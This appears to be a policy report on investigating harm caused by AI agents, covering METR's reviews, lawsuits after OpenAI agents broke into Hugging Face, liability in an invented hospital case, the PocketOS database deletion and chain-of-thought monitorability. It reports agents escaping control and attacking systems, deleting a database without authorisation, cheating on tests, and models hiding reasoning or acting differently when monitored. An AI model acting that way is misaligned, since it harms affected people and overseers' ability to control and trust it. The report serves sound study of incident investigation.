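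METR's two reports on Anthropic that autumn assessed the company's risks and research rather than investigating an incident, but they show how access affects what the public can learn. The first, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the Risk Report because the review began before the new access. Anthropic could have redacted the review or stopped its publication. It redacted nothing, and its comments led only to minor changes.

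The second used much deeper access. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research and development. This time Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the researchers had found most informative. It said it was removing confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and disclose whether its findings depended significantly on redacted material. It also listed the important evidence that it could and could not discuss.

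Anthropic's reason is plausible, since details of how a company speeds up its research could help competitors do the same. But readers had to take more on trust in the report that drew on better evidence. This is a considerable problem because, as METR noted, much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. METR can say that something is missing, but unlike the NTSB, it has no power to publish the missing material.

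In the hospital case, the two patients' families would probably want to see the part of the plan that mentioned the wards, as well as METR's assurance that the model had put too much weight on savings. If the developer redacted that part as a trade secret, the families would have to ask a court for access. Two lawsuits over the Hugging Face break-in are already under way. Liu reports that the group Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology sued OpenAI in a California court in September 2026. The state brought its own suit in November, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (2026).

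### Records that the developer does not have

OpenAI could show the researchers its transcripts because they came from its own tests. The records of the hospital's agent would contain other parties' business information, and possibly patients' details. Health privacy law or its contract with the vendor might stop the developer from sharing these records with METR. Some business customers also arrange for a developer not to keep their data, in which case the vendor or the hospital group could have the only copy of the plan.

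If the developer had the complete log and everyone agreed to let the researchers read it, the researchers could see the agent postpone the payments and offer six megawatts to the utility. They might also be able to show that the same model often treats ward cooling as optional when it has an ambitious savings target, which would be the best explanation of step 2 that anyone could offer.

The researchers still could not see why the distributor's software cancelled the antibiotics when a phone call might have settled the bill. The hospital group would know who had approved the agent's permissions and whether an engineer had warned against enrolling the wards. Only the patients' records could show whether the second-choice drugs or the heat had caused the deaths. The bank would know whether it had sent an alert about the daily limit. None of these organisations would have to answer a letter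 from METR, and the hospital group's lawyers would probably advise it not to.

The work at OpenAI had a simpler version of this problem. The researchers focused on the agents' behaviour and relied on timelines from Hugging Face and OpenAI for some technical details of the damage. Hugging Face, a technology company with the skills to analyse the attack and a reason to warn others, had published its own analysis, which counted about 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days. The researchers also did not investigate whether agents had used the same message board to attack anyone else, even though OpenAI had said that the agents had compromised credentials on four other platforms.

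An investigation inside the developer also cannot begin until the developer knows that its model was involved. According to The Decoder, OpenAI took at least a week from the first signs of trouble to realise that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, which had already contacted the FBI. Those agents were running on OpenAI's computers. In the hospital case, the developer would be running the model behind a vendor's product, for a customer it might never have heard of, and the plan would look like ordinary financial work among millions of other tasks. Before METR's researchers could find the plan, someone at the hospitals would have to connect the missing antibiotics to the agent and tell the developer which account to search.

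## Courts and enforcement agencies, and whether blame should be kept apart from cause

METR's researchers entered OpenAI at the company's invitation, but courts and enforcement agencies can investigate without one. They can order a company to hand over documents, question its staff under oath, and make it pay compensation or change how it works. Some people therefore want them to lead when an AI agent causes harm. Safety boards, by contrast, look for causes without assigning blame, so the choice depends largely on whether looking for someone to blame helps or hinders the search for causes.

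### The case for investigators who can impose consequences

A civil court's power does not depend on which industry a company is in. If the families of the two patients in the hospital case sued, their lawyers could demand the agent's instructions and permissions from the hospital group. They could also subpoena the vendor, the developer, the bank, the utility and the medicine distributor. The families would start from the deaths and have good reason to trace the missing antibiotics back to the postponed payments, and then to the agent's plan. Evidence would be harder to get from the cloud host, because federal privacy law generally stops it from giving private litigants the contents of a customer's files. The families would have to get those from the customer.

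A lawsuit can compensate victims, which a safety board cannot do, and the prospect of paying damages gives companies a reason to take care. A vendor deciding whether to test its purchasing agent on energy contracts would weigh the cost of the tests against the cost of a trial.

General Motors' faulty ignition switches show how much a lawsuit can uncover. Brooke Melton, a nurse in Georgia, died in 2010 when her Chevrolet Cobalt lost power and crashed. The federal road safety regulator twice decided against opening a formal investigation into airbags that failed to inflate in such cars. An engineer working for the Melton family's lawyer then took apart switches from different years and found that GM had changed the part without changing its number. GM began recalling cars in February 2014, and its compensation fund eventually accepted claims for 124 deaths.

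But the recall came almost four years after the crash and five months after Melton's parents had settled with GM on confidential terms. Most civil cases end in a settlement, and a company may pay more for one that keeps its documents private. The families in the hospital case could reasonably accept such an offer, and other hospitals using the same agent might then not learn what caused the harm.

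### What enforcement agencies have done since the Hugging Face break-in

According to MLex's *US state AGs tell OpenAI to preserve materials* (2026), 15 state attorneys general wrote to OpenAI about two weeks after it disclosed the break-in. They told it to preserve everything related to the intrusion, including any use of other accounts or services. The letter came too late to save the messages that OpenAI had already erased. A similar letter would be valuable in the hospital case, where several companies might otherwise delete their logs on schedule.

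California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced a subpoena to OpenAI at the end of September (California Attorney General, 2026, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*). He sued the company on 16 November. He wants a judge to order it to change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

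California Attorney General Bonta's complaint, *The People of the State of California v. OpenAI Foundation*, relies on the state's unfair competition law, which covers unlawful, unfair and deceptive business practices, and on public nuisance law, which covers unreasonable interference with something the public shares, such as its safety. Bonta alleges that the break-in was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI knew the models were dangerous but tested them in a flawed environment, without the safeguards it builds into released models. He also alleges that the company ignored or missed signs in the preceding weeks that agents had escaped, and that it failed to follow its own policies.

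None of this has gone to trial yet. OpenAI told Boone that the suit appeared to single it out over a challenge that every major AI lab had identified, and that it had published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards. Still, the complaint covers OpenAI's safeguards, which METR's researchers had agreed not to assess. A lawyer trying to prove that a company was careless has to start with its safeguards.

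The complaint says OpenAI admitted to Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Bonta complains that the company otherwise answered his subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen external communications. METR had no legal power, yet it had read full transcripts and talked to staff.

This comparison supports the view that the threat of punishment makes companies say less. But it is only one case, and the requests differed in scope, since METR had agreed to a narrow set of questions and Bonta wanted the full range of incidents. OpenAI also says it engaged constructively with his office. Still, anything the company gave Bonta could become evidence against it, and competent lawyers would have taken that into account. However, Bonta can now ask a judge to order disclosure, which METR could not have done if OpenAI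 had turned it away.

The Federal Trade Commission is gathering evidence too. On 14 October it sent OpenAI and Anthropic civil investigative demands, a type of subpoena. According to an anonymous source cited in Bot Mutiny's *FTC Subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic, Axios Reports* (2026), each demand was more than 50 pages long and asked about security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies. Curi (2026) reported in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* that on 26 October the agency demanded testimony from Anthropic executives.

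The request for marketing materials reflects the FTC's focus on unfair and deceptive practices. The agency could learn a great deal about causes during its inquiry. But if the vendor in the hospital case had described its product honestly, the FTC might close the case without publishing anything about the agent's plan.

The same source said the FTC would later send demands to third-party AI organisations. If the FTC demanded METR's interview notes, OpenAI's researchers would learn that in talking to METR they had in effect also been talking to an enforcement agency. Outside researchers could not honestly promise confidentiality to the next company's staff unless the law allowed them to keep that promise.

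A criminal inquiry would have the strongest powers, including search warrants. Hugging Face contacted the FBI before OpenAI realised that its own agents were responsible, but federal prosecutors do not appear to have announced any charges. The main federal law against hacking applies to someone who enters a computer intentionally and without authorisation. Prosecutors cannot charge the agents themselves, and the published evidence does not suggest that anyone at OpenAI wanted the break-in. Prosecutors who decide against charges usually publish no account of what they found, and secrecy rules limit how they share evidence that a grand jury has heard. Criminal investigators in the hospital case could therefore collect the best evidence but share very little of it with others.

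### Who would be responsible in the hospital case

Four areas of law would largely determine how responsibility is divided among the developer, the vendor, the hospital group and the companies that provided its tools.

Negligence means causing harm by failing to take reasonable care. The hospital group would be the easiest to sue because it owed its patients a duty of care, gave the agent wide permissions and set a tight deadline. The families would still have to prove that the second-choice drugs or the heat caused the deaths, and that this kind of harm was foreseeable. A late payment leading to a cancelled delivery seems foreseeable enough for a hospital, which knows what it buys from the distributor, but less clearly so for a developer that has never heard of either company.

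Product liability makes a seller pay for injuries caused by a defective product, sometimes even if the seller was careful. Courts have long disagreed about whether software is a product. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida let product liability claims proceed against Character Technologies, whose chatbot a 14-year-old had used before his suicide. Florida's own suit against OpenAI calls ChatGPT a defective product, according to The Next Web's *Florida becomes the first state to sue OpenAI*. Private plaintiffs are taking the same approach. Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) alleges a defective design and a failure to warn, as well as negligence in case the product claims fail.

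In the hospital case, the families could argue that the vendor's product was defective because it treated ward cooling as spare load unless told otherwise. The model's developer would have a better defence, because American courts generally do not hold the supplier of a sound component responsible for a defect in the finished product unless the supplier took a substantial part in designing that product. The families would want to show that the model was unsound, for example because it had learned in training to put numerical targets ahead of vaguer limits. METR did not get that evidence at OpenAI.

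Agency law makes a person or company responsible for what somebody else does with its authority and on its behalf. An AI agent cannot be an agent in this sense, because it is not a legal person, but courts have been reluctant to let organisations avoid liability for that reason. In 2024, a Canadian tribunal heard that Air Canada's chatbot had given a passenger wrong information about bereavement fares. The airline suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" and ordered the airline to pay. The same year, a federal judge in California allowed a job applicant to argue that Workday, which sells hiring software, had acted as an agent of the employers that used the software to reject applicants. By similar reasoning, the vendor in the hospital case might share responsibility for purchasing decisions that the hospital group had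 delegated to the vendor's product.

Contract law would determine how the companies divided the costs. Nearly every US state has a statute under which automated systems can form a contract even if no human reviews it. The hospital group could therefore owe the utility for the missing megawatts even though nobody there had read the offer. The vendor's contract probably caps what the hospital group can recover from the vendor, perhaps at a year's fees. That cap would not bind the families, who never signed the contract.

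| Organisation | Strongest argument against it | Its likely reply |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital group | It gave the agent wide permissions without checking its plan | The vendor sold the product for this purpose |
| Vendor | It let one agent postpone payments and sell ward cooling | The hospital group chose the permissions |
| Developer | It trained the model to put targets ahead of patient care | It supplied a general component and did not design the product |
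| Bank | It accepted 212 changes without raising a question | The instructions were valid |
| Utility | It never asked what the promised reduction included | The customer made the promise, and the utility's terms limit its liability |
| Distributor | It cancelled antibiotics without phoning the hospital | Its contract let it stop supplying overdue accounts |

Since January 2026, a California statute has barred anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from defending a lawsuit by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Defendants can still dispute whether they were careless and whether the harm was foreseeable. The statute rules out the weakest excuse in the hospital case, but every reply in the table is still available.

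European victims will soon find it easier to prove their case. EU countries have until 9 December 2026 to adopt a directive that treats software, including AI, as a product. A claimant with a plausible case can ask a court to order the company to disclose relevant evidence, such as an AI agent's log. If the company refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. The rule helps only claimants who already suspect a particular product.

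Each company would try to blame another at trial, which would bring out a lot of evidence. But a judge needs to resolve only the claims before the court. If the utility's terms protected it from the families' claims, perhaps nobody would have a reason to ask why its scheme had accepted the cooling of hospital wards, and the utility could go on accepting it from other hospitals.

### Whether people speak more freely when the law protects them

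People who want to keep blame apart from cause argue that witnesses will be frank only if nobody can use their words against them. For example, a manager might have approved the agent's permissions after reading only half of the vendor's instructions. An investigator needs to know this, because the instructions may have been too long for anyone to finish. But if a lawsuit were pending, the manager's lawyer would advise saying as little as possible. Opponents argue that a company can use the same protection to hide what it knew, leaving victims' families without a remedy and the company without much reason to change.

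Aviation has the longest record on whether to keep blame apart from cause. In December 1974 a TWA airliner hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board, after its crew misunderstood when they could safely descend. A United Airlines crew had made the same mistake six weeks earlier and narrowly avoided a crash. United warned its own pilots, but TWA's pilots never heard about it. The Federal Aviation Administration set up a reporting system the next year. Pilots did not trust the agency because it could suspend their licences, so NASA, which cannot punish them, took over the reports in 1976.

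NASA removes names and other identifying details from the reports before it shares what it has learned. The FAA may not use the reports for enforcement unless they concern accidents or crimes. A pilot who has broken a rule can also avoid a fine or suspension by filing a report within ten days, if the violation was inadvertent and the pilot has had no other in the past five years. The FAA can still record the violation. The system has received more than two million reports, which is good evidence that people will report their mistakes voluntarily to a neutral body in return for fairly modest protection.

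The promise protects individuals and excludes accidents, so a report about the two deaths in the hospital case would get no immunity. Aviation's experience therefore supports protecting an engineer who reports that an agent nearly sold a ward's cooling. It provides much less evidence on whether to protect a vendor after patients have died, which is closer to what the White House's Super Intelligence Force had in mind when it recommended easing liability for companies that disclose incidents.

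Courts have sometimes ordered the disclosure of aviation's confidential safety records. Many airlines run programmes in which crews report safety problems to the airline, the FAA and usually a union. After a Comair flight crashed in Kentucky in 2006, killing 49 people, a federal judge ordered the airline to give the victims' families reports from its programme. Another judge had protected similar records after an earlier crash in Colombia. The airlines had warned that pilots would stop reporting, but the programmes survived the Kentucky ruling. Most pilots probably care more about protection from their employer and the licensing authority than about a small chance that their reports will be used in a lawsuit against the airline.

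Health care is a closer match for the hospital case, and its results are less encouraging. Under a 2005 federal law, hospitals can send analyses of their errors to patient safety organisations, and litigants generally cannot obtain those analyses. Most states already protected some internal reviews by doctors. Yet when the health department's inspector general studied Medicare patients who were in hospital in October 2008, it found that staff had reported only about 14% of harmful events to their hospitals' own incident systems. The federal protection was very new, but the main reason for the low rate was that staff had not thought of the events as something to report, rather than that they feared lawsuits. Doctors in the hospital case might similarly attribute the deaths to a drug shortage and a heatwave, and immunity would not then prompt them to report the purchasing software.

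In 2004, by contrast, Florida voters gave patients a constitutional right to see hospital records about medical errors. A Jacksonville hospital later argued that federal law protected some of these records because the hospital had put them into its patient safety system. The Florida Supreme Court rejected this argument in 2017, partly because state law already required the hospital to keep such reports. Without such a limit, a company could make an ordinary record secret by filing it in a protected system. The vendor could likewise make its test results secret by giving them to investigators, if a law on AI incidents protected everything a company gave them.

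Compensation and candour can also support each other. From the early 2000s, the University of Michigan's hospitals began telling patients about errors, apologising and offering payment when the care had been poor. Researchers reported in 2010 that new claims had fallen from about 7 to 4.5 per 100,000 patient visits and that cases ended sooner. Claims were falling across Michigan, so the programme may not explain the whole drop, but the result suggests that hospitals can admit fault without ruinous consequences. The hospital group could do the same without a new law, although its insurer might object, and it could not make the vendor or the developer take part.

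There seems to be a strong case for protecting individuals who report mistakes, but only a weak one for protecting companies from the consequences of serious harm. Companies have other reasons to report, including legal deadlines, and they can be dishonest on a larger scale than one frightened employee can.

### The false tip to the Philadelphia police

An incident that harmed nobody helps show what immunity could and could not improve. On the night of 18 July 2026, an Anthropic model, Claude Haiku 4.5, sent the Philadelphia police a tip about an unsolved murder, claiming to remember seeing someone who matched the description near the scene. According to ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026), the model was inventing and carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. Its instructions barred it from logging in, entering personal data or submitting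 anything destructive, but not from filling in forms. The police system flagged the tip as spam, so it never reached a detective.

Anthropic took 72 days to find the tip, on 28 September, and nine more to tell the police, on 7 October. The police called the "two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident" unacceptable. That phrase combines two delays that have different remedies.

Better monitoring could shorten the first delay. A rule barring the model from submitting forms on live websites would have prevented the incident. Legal protection might help a little, because a company that fears liability has less reason to look for problems. The second delay was a choice once somebody at Anthropic knew, and a clear deadline or a promise of leniency could change that choice within days. If reporting laws had covered the tip, a delay of nine days would have met California's 15-day limit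 but missed New York's 72-hour limit.

The aviation system handles this problem sensibly by counting its ten-day reporting deadline from the violation, or from when the pilot became aware of it or should have. Under this rule, the nine days after discovery in the Philadelphia case would just qualify for leniency, but Anthropic would also have to explain why it should not have found the tip sooner. A company that avoided looking for violations for a year would not be protected just because it reported promptly after finding one.

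The hospital case would need more than one reporting deadline. The agent postpones the payments on day 2, and patients deteriorate on days 8 and 9. The hospital group might discover the connection weeks later, and the developer later still. If the law counted only from the developer's discovery, the deadline would not start until the hospital group chose to tell the developer. A deployer needs its own duty to notify the vendor and the developer, as well as the authorities.

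### Protecting interviews while leaving the facts open

The dispute is easier to manage when the law treats statements to investigators differently from records that existed before the investigation. The High Court in England drew this distinction after a vintage jet crashed onto a road during an air show at Shoreham in August 2015, killing 11 men. The police wanted the Air Accidents Investigation Branch to hand over the pilot's interviews and cockpit film. In 2016 the court released the film but refused to release the interviews, because disclosing interviews would discourage people from speaking to investigators after future accidents.

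The NTSB's bar on using its reports in damages suits similarly separates conclusions from facts. In England, by contrast, the Court of Appeal allowed a bereaved family in 2014 to rely on an accident report by the same British investigators, and there is no obvious sign that witnesses have since stopped cooperating. This suggests that investigators need firm protection for interviews more than for published conclusions.

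For the hospital case, a law could divide the material like this:

- The courts could use the activity log, the agent's permissions, the payment records, the building controls' data and any tests the vendor ran before the incident.
- Nobody could use interviews with investigators to sue, prosecute or dismiss the person who gave them, unless that person had lied.
- The investigators' working notes and drafts would stay private, and they would publish their final report.

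Under this arrangement, the families could use the log to prove that the agent had sold the wards' cooling, and the permissions file to prove that the hospital group had allowed it. They could not quote what the manager told investigators about skipping half the instructions. Their lawyers could still question the manager about it under oath, because the protection covers statements to investigators without making the facts themselves secret.

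Even protection this narrow can make a later prosecution harder. In the United States, individuals can refuse to give answers that might incriminate them, though companies cannot. Congress and prosecutors can override a refusal by promising not to use the answers, or any evidence derived from them, against the witness. Congress gave this protection in 1987 to Oliver North, a White House aide who testified about secret arms sales to Iran. A jury later convicted him of three crimes, but an appeals court set the convictions aside because his protected testimony might have influenced the trial witnesses. In the hospital case, if somebody had deliberately hidden an instruction in an invoice, investigators who offered protection too early could make that person very hard to convict. Investigators should secure the logs and consult prosecutors before promising anything to a possible attacker.

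The agent's chain of thought should be treated like the cockpit film, because the model wrote it before anyone was investigating. But companies decide what to record, and a vendor that knows a single sentence about ward cooling could make it lose a lawsuit may delete reasoning text after a day or never store it. Opening these records to the courts would therefore work only if companies also had a duty to keep them.

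## Whether an agent's causal chain can be reconstructed

Whoever investigates the hospital case will have to trace two deaths back to a plan an agent wrote about a week earlier. Investigators have reconstructed what agents did in several real incidents, usually with help from the companies involved. Explaining why an agent did something is harder, because the cause could be the model's training, the instructions and tools people gave it, or a single bad inference.

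### Sorting the possible causes

The framework from Ezell and colleagues lists system factors, contextual factors and cognitive errors as causes for investigators to check. System factors stay the same from one task to the next. They include the model's training, the system prompt (instructions that apply to every task) and the scaffolding (ordinary software that carries text and commands between the model and its tools).

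Even a model's developer can struggle to trace what caused its behavior. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made its GPT-4o model excessively flattering. The company later said that several changes to the model's training had each looked beneficial but may have caused the problem in combination. An outside investigator who tested the changes one at a time could easily have found no problem with any of them.

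Contextual factors are specific to a task and its surroundings. In the hospital case they include the deadline, the agent's permissions and the information it received. If the building controls listed ward cooling as "adjustable load", the agent had some reason to treat it that way.

The offer of ward cooling could have come from a cognitive error at any of four stages:

- Observation: the controls identified the load as ward cooling, but the agent overlooked the label.
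- Understanding: the agent read the label but did not connect warmer wards with harm to patients.
- Decision-making: the agent recognised the danger and put the savings target first.
- Action: the agent meant to leave the wards out but sent the utility the wrong figure.

All four errors would produce the same six-megawatt offer, but they need different remedies. A clearer label might prevent an oversight but would do little if the model had identified the risk and proceeded anyway. Ezell and colleagues use these terms for visible flaws in an agent's behavior, without assuming that it thinks like a person.

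The categories can also overlap. If the vendor had written a general preference for savings into the system prompt, an investigator could call that a system factor or part of the task. Ezell and colleagues recommend choosing the category that best helps find a remedy. That would suit a safety board, but in a lawsuit the vendor would have good reason to argue for the category that implicated the hospital group.

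### The evidence for each cause

| Evidence | What it includes | What it can help explain | Who would probably hold it in the hospital case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activity logs | Instructions, outside information, reasoning text, tool calls, times | All three types of cause | Vendor, hospital group, developer or cloud host |
| System documentation | Training methods, scaffolding code, records of changes | System factors | Developer for the model, vendor for the product |
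| Access to the same model and settings | The exact version, and settings that control randomness | All three types, through reruns | Developer |
| Information about tools | Permissions, errors, the state of an account before and after | Contextual factors | Bank, utility, hospital group |

Ezell and colleagues want companies to log every component of an agent, including the scaffolding. This could matter a great deal in the hospital case if, for example, the vendor's software shortened the building controls' reply to save space and cut the word "ward". Investigators with only the model's log would find that the agent never saw the label, but they would need the scaffolding's log to learn why.

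Investigators need records of changes because the product may be different by the time they examine it. *Exploring the AI Incident Documentation Practice* (Turri, 2026) lists data updates, retraining and the response to an earlier incident as points at which an AI system can go wrong. If a vendor quietly corrected its product on day 12, investigators might end up studying an agent that no longer had the fault.

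The table leaves out the choices people made around the agent. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), a report on insuring AI agents, proposes that investigators also ask whether a company used the system for something it was not designed to do, or ignored warnings from testing. In the hospital group's case, investigators would look for the email in which somebody approved the permissions. Such records are easier to interpret than a model's training data, and in the Tempe crash they led to the longest-lasting recommendations.

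Ezell and colleagues suggest that companies keep logs for a default period and extend it when an incident needs more investigation. They suggest longer periods for agents that help with financial decisions or can buy things, but do not set a fixed period. They cite Anthropic's 2025 practice of keeping inputs and outputs for 30 days by default and for up to two years after a detected violation of its usage policies.

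Thirty days looks too short a time to keep logs for an agent that can spend money or control equipment. Anthropic needed 72 days to find the false tip to the Philadelphia police, and that involved only its own model. In the hospital case, several organisations would have to share information before anyone suspected the agent. Keeping logs longer increases the risk that someone steals them, and they may contain patients' details. Agreements under which a developer keeps no data can protect patients, but they should require somebody else in the chain to keep a secure copy.

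The EU AI Act will require companies to keep the automatic logs of high-risk systems for at least six months. That would probably be long enough for the hospital case, but a purchasing agent is unlikely to count as high-risk.

### The PocketOS database deletion

The deletion that prompted Hsu's trial report was small enough to trace from start to finish. On 24 April 2026, PocketOS, a Utah company that makes software for car-rental businesses, was using an agent in the programming tool Cursor, running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The agent sent a single command to Railway, which hosted PocketOS's data, and deleted the database that PocketOS's customers relied on. The incident took about nine seconds.

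The next day, PocketOS's chief executive wrote on X that the agent had "confessed in writing". People online blamed the chief executive, Railway, Cursor or Anthropic. Hsu instead looked for the conditions that let one command do so much damage. Using public sources and AI help, he provisionally identified a causal chain with four links.

1. The agent issued the deletion command, which did not belong to any coherent task that PocketOS had authorised.
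2. The agent's working files contained a long-lived access token, a kind of password for software, with authority over the live database. PocketOS had apparently thought of the agent as a development assistant that could not touch live systems.
3. Railway's programming interface carried out the deletion immediately. Its website and command-line tool had stricter safeguards, but the agent did not go through them.
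4. The backups that PocketOS could see on Railway became inaccessible through the same deletion. The company's latest copy elsewhere was about three months old.

Breaking almost any link in the chain would have prevented the loss or made it much smaller. A token with narrower permissions would have made the command fail, and a waiting period would have given somebody a chance to cancel it. A recent backup held elsewhere would have limited the loss to changes made since then. Hsu's report points out that a person or an automated script with the same token could also have deleted the database.

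The report is convincing about the token, the interface and the backups, because an engineer can check how they worked without knowing anything about the model. It is weaker on the agent, because Hsu could not determine why it chose to delete anything without Cursor's or Anthropic's internal records. Claude Opus 4.7, one of the models that helped draft the report, came from the same developer as the model that sent the command. This does not make the conclusion wrong, but an official investigation should avoid using a model from the same developer if it can.

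The agent's written confession does not fill the gap, because the agent produced it after the deletion.

Both the hospital case and the PocketOS case involved excessive permissions and other companies' systems that acted automatically. But PocketOS knew at once that it had lost its database, and only four companies were involved. In the hospital case, several days and a distributor's billing software separated the agent's payment changes from the harm to patients.

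### Testing a cause by rerunning the agent

A log records the order of events, but one step can come before another without causing it. Replay testing can measure how much a step contributed by rerunning the agent many times with and without a change to that step.

The calculation is simple:

Effect of the step = (harmful unchanged runs ÷ all unchanged runs) − (harmful changed runs ÷ all changed runs)

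In an invented example, investigators suspect that the agent offered ward cooling to the utility because the building controls described it as "adjustable load". They cannot reproduce the patients' deaths, so they rerun the agent and count a run as harmful if its offer includes any ward cooling. This happens in 62 of 100 runs with the original description and in 9 of 100 with the description "ward cooling, needed for patients".

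The effect is 0.62 − 0.09 = 0.53, or 53 percentage points. With 100 runs of each kind, the margin of error is about 11 points either way, so chance is a very unlikely explanation.

Lawyers would want to know whether the offer in the actual incident would have included the wards if the description had been clearer. The same numbers partly answer this. Out of every 100 runs, 62 were harmful with the original description, and at most 9 of those would still have been harmful with the new one. The change would therefore have prevented harm in at least 53 of the 62 runs, or about 85%, assuming that the test closely matched the real conditions and that the observed rates are accurate.

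Smaller effects take far more runs to detect. If removing the deadline reduced the share of harmful runs only from 62% to 58%, investigators would need more than 2,000 runs with the deadline and as many without it to have a good chance of distinguishing the effect from luck.

Investigators can also restart the agent by giving it the original log up to a chosen point. If few runs end in an offer of ward cooling when restarted just before the agent read the controls' reply, but most do when restarted just after, the reply was probably the turning point. *Thought Anchors* (Bogdan et al., 2025) used a similar method to study individual sentences in a model's reasoning, generating 100 continuations from each point and comparing the final answers. Sentences that set out a plan or reconsidered an earlier step tended to have the most influence.

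Replay could also help divide responsibility between the developer and the vendor. Trout and colleagues suggest rerunning the prompts on the underlying model without the vendor's software. If the model alone still offered ward cooling about as often, the vendor's software would be a less likely cause. Insurers would find this useful because they may want to exclude losses that originate in a model shared by thousands of customers. The report's corresponding author works for an AI underwriting company, which has a commercial interest in making such losses easier to attribute. But Trout and colleagues expect few claims to be large enough to justify this work.

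### What makes replay unreliable

The most obvious problem is that investigators may be unable to run the model involved. Outside researchers at OpenAI could not run the research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack, because the company had restricted access to it. A commercial developer might retire the hospital agent's model within a year, or update it without changing its name. A newer model from the same developer might behave differently, so testing it would provide little evidence about the old one. Developers could solve this fairly cheaply by keeping an encrypted copy of each model they release.

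Outside systems are harder to preserve. Investigators should not send the bank another 100 sets of postponed payments, so they would need a simulation. They could play back the replies that the bank and the utility gave, but those cover only the path the agent took. If a rerun asked the utility a new question, somebody would have to invent the answer, and the result would depend partly on that invention. Trout and colleagues note that if an agent followed a malicious instruction on somebody else's website, the text may have changed or disappeared by the time anyone looked for it.

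Several causes can also each be enough on their own. Suppose that describing the cooling more clearly left 60 of 100 runs harmful, and that lowering the savings target left 61, but that making both changes left only 8. Each cause was then enough to produce the offer without the other. An investigator who tested only one change at a time might conclude that neither cause mattered, and the vendor and the hospital group could each present a test that seemed to clear them.

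Testing causes in combination solves this problem, but the number of runs grows quickly. Ten possible causes, each present or absent, make 1,024 combinations, and running each one 100 times would require more than 100,000 runs of a task that originally took ten days. Investigators would have to shorten the task and use other evidence to choose which combinations to test.

Finally, the model may behave differently in a test. Ifeng (2026), a Chinese news site, reported that the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had found that models sometimes change their behaviour when they are monitored. A hospital agent that recognised a simulation might be more careful with the wards, or less careful because no patient was at risk. If investigators could get logs of ordinary use by other customers, they could compare them with the reruns to look for signs of this.

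### Software that finds the faulty step

A long task can produce far more text than investigators can read, especially when several agents work together, so researchers have tested whether AI can find the step that caused a failure. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang et al., 2025) introduced the Who&When benchmark, which contains failure logs from 127 multi-agent systems. Human experts marked the agent responsible and the decisive error, meaning the earliest step whose correction would have made the task succeed.

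The best method identified the right agent 53.5% of the time, but the best score for finding the right step was 14.2%, so an investigator who relied on these methods in 2025 would usually have examined the wrong step. Reading the whole log at once worked better for identifying the agent, while going through it step by step worked better for finding the error.

Two later projects improved on this by making the search more like replay. *Abduct, Act, Predict* (2025) had a model infer a hidden cause, propose the smallest correction and predict what would have happened next. This method found the right step 47% of the time on the benchmark's automatically generated systems, compared with 17% for the earlier approach, and 29% of the time on hand-built systems.

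*AgenTracer* (2025) replayed failed runs with corrected steps. It also planted errors in successful runs, so the location of each fault was known in advance. A small model trained on these examples outperformed much larger commercial models on the Who&When benchmark by up to 18%.

All these scores come from 2025, and current models would probably do considerably better. But the benchmark is easier than the hospital case, because each log is complete and the task has clearly failed. The hospital agent's log would show a plan that met its savings target until the payments fell due, and the harm would appear only in other organisations' records. Caution is also warranted because a much newer model made errors when it analysed the Hugging Face transcripts.

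For now, investigators should probably use these tools to decide which passages to read first. A list of 20 suspicious steps that included the right one would save weeks of work, even if the tool ranked a wrong step first. But a court or safety board would still need a person to check the passage, and preferably a replay test, before accepting that the step had caused anything.

### What a chain of thought can prove

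The most direct evidence of an agent's reasons is the text it wrote before acting. Ezell and colleagues describe an OpenAI agent that openly planned, in its chain of thought, to cheat on a programming test by skipping the checks on its code. If the hospital agent had written, before postponing the payment, that the distributor might suspend deliveries but probably not before the quarter ended, it would be very hard to argue that the agent had not foreseen the risk.

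A model's failure to mention a factor in its explanation proves much less than a mention does. Turpin and colleagues (2023) gave models multiple-choice examples in which the correct answer was always A. The models then tended to choose A on new questions, even when A was wrong, and their explanations did not mention the pattern. Training can make this problem worse. Ezell and colleagues cite research in which penalising a model for thinking about cheating led it to hide the behaviour.

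AISI's latest tests suggest that AI models will more often leave their reasoning unwritten. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening, some faster than AISI expected. Models can increasingly solve hard problems without writing down their working. According to Ifeng, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra did this with mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. For models AISI had tested earlier, the limit was about six minutes.

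Deciding to count ward cooling as spare load is far easier than either kind of problem. A person could make that mistake in a few seconds, and a model might not have needed to write anything about it. Investigators could therefore have the agent's entire chain of thought and find nothing in it that explains the offer.

Models are also getting better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, although they still struggle to do this over tens of thousands of words. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* treated the lack of control as a reassuring limitation. By November, OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* had linked greater control to reinforcement learning and to training on text from other models. It also found that models that were better at predicting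 text before reinforcement learning could do more without written reasoning. OpenAI concluded that its models would become harder to monitor through their chains of thought.

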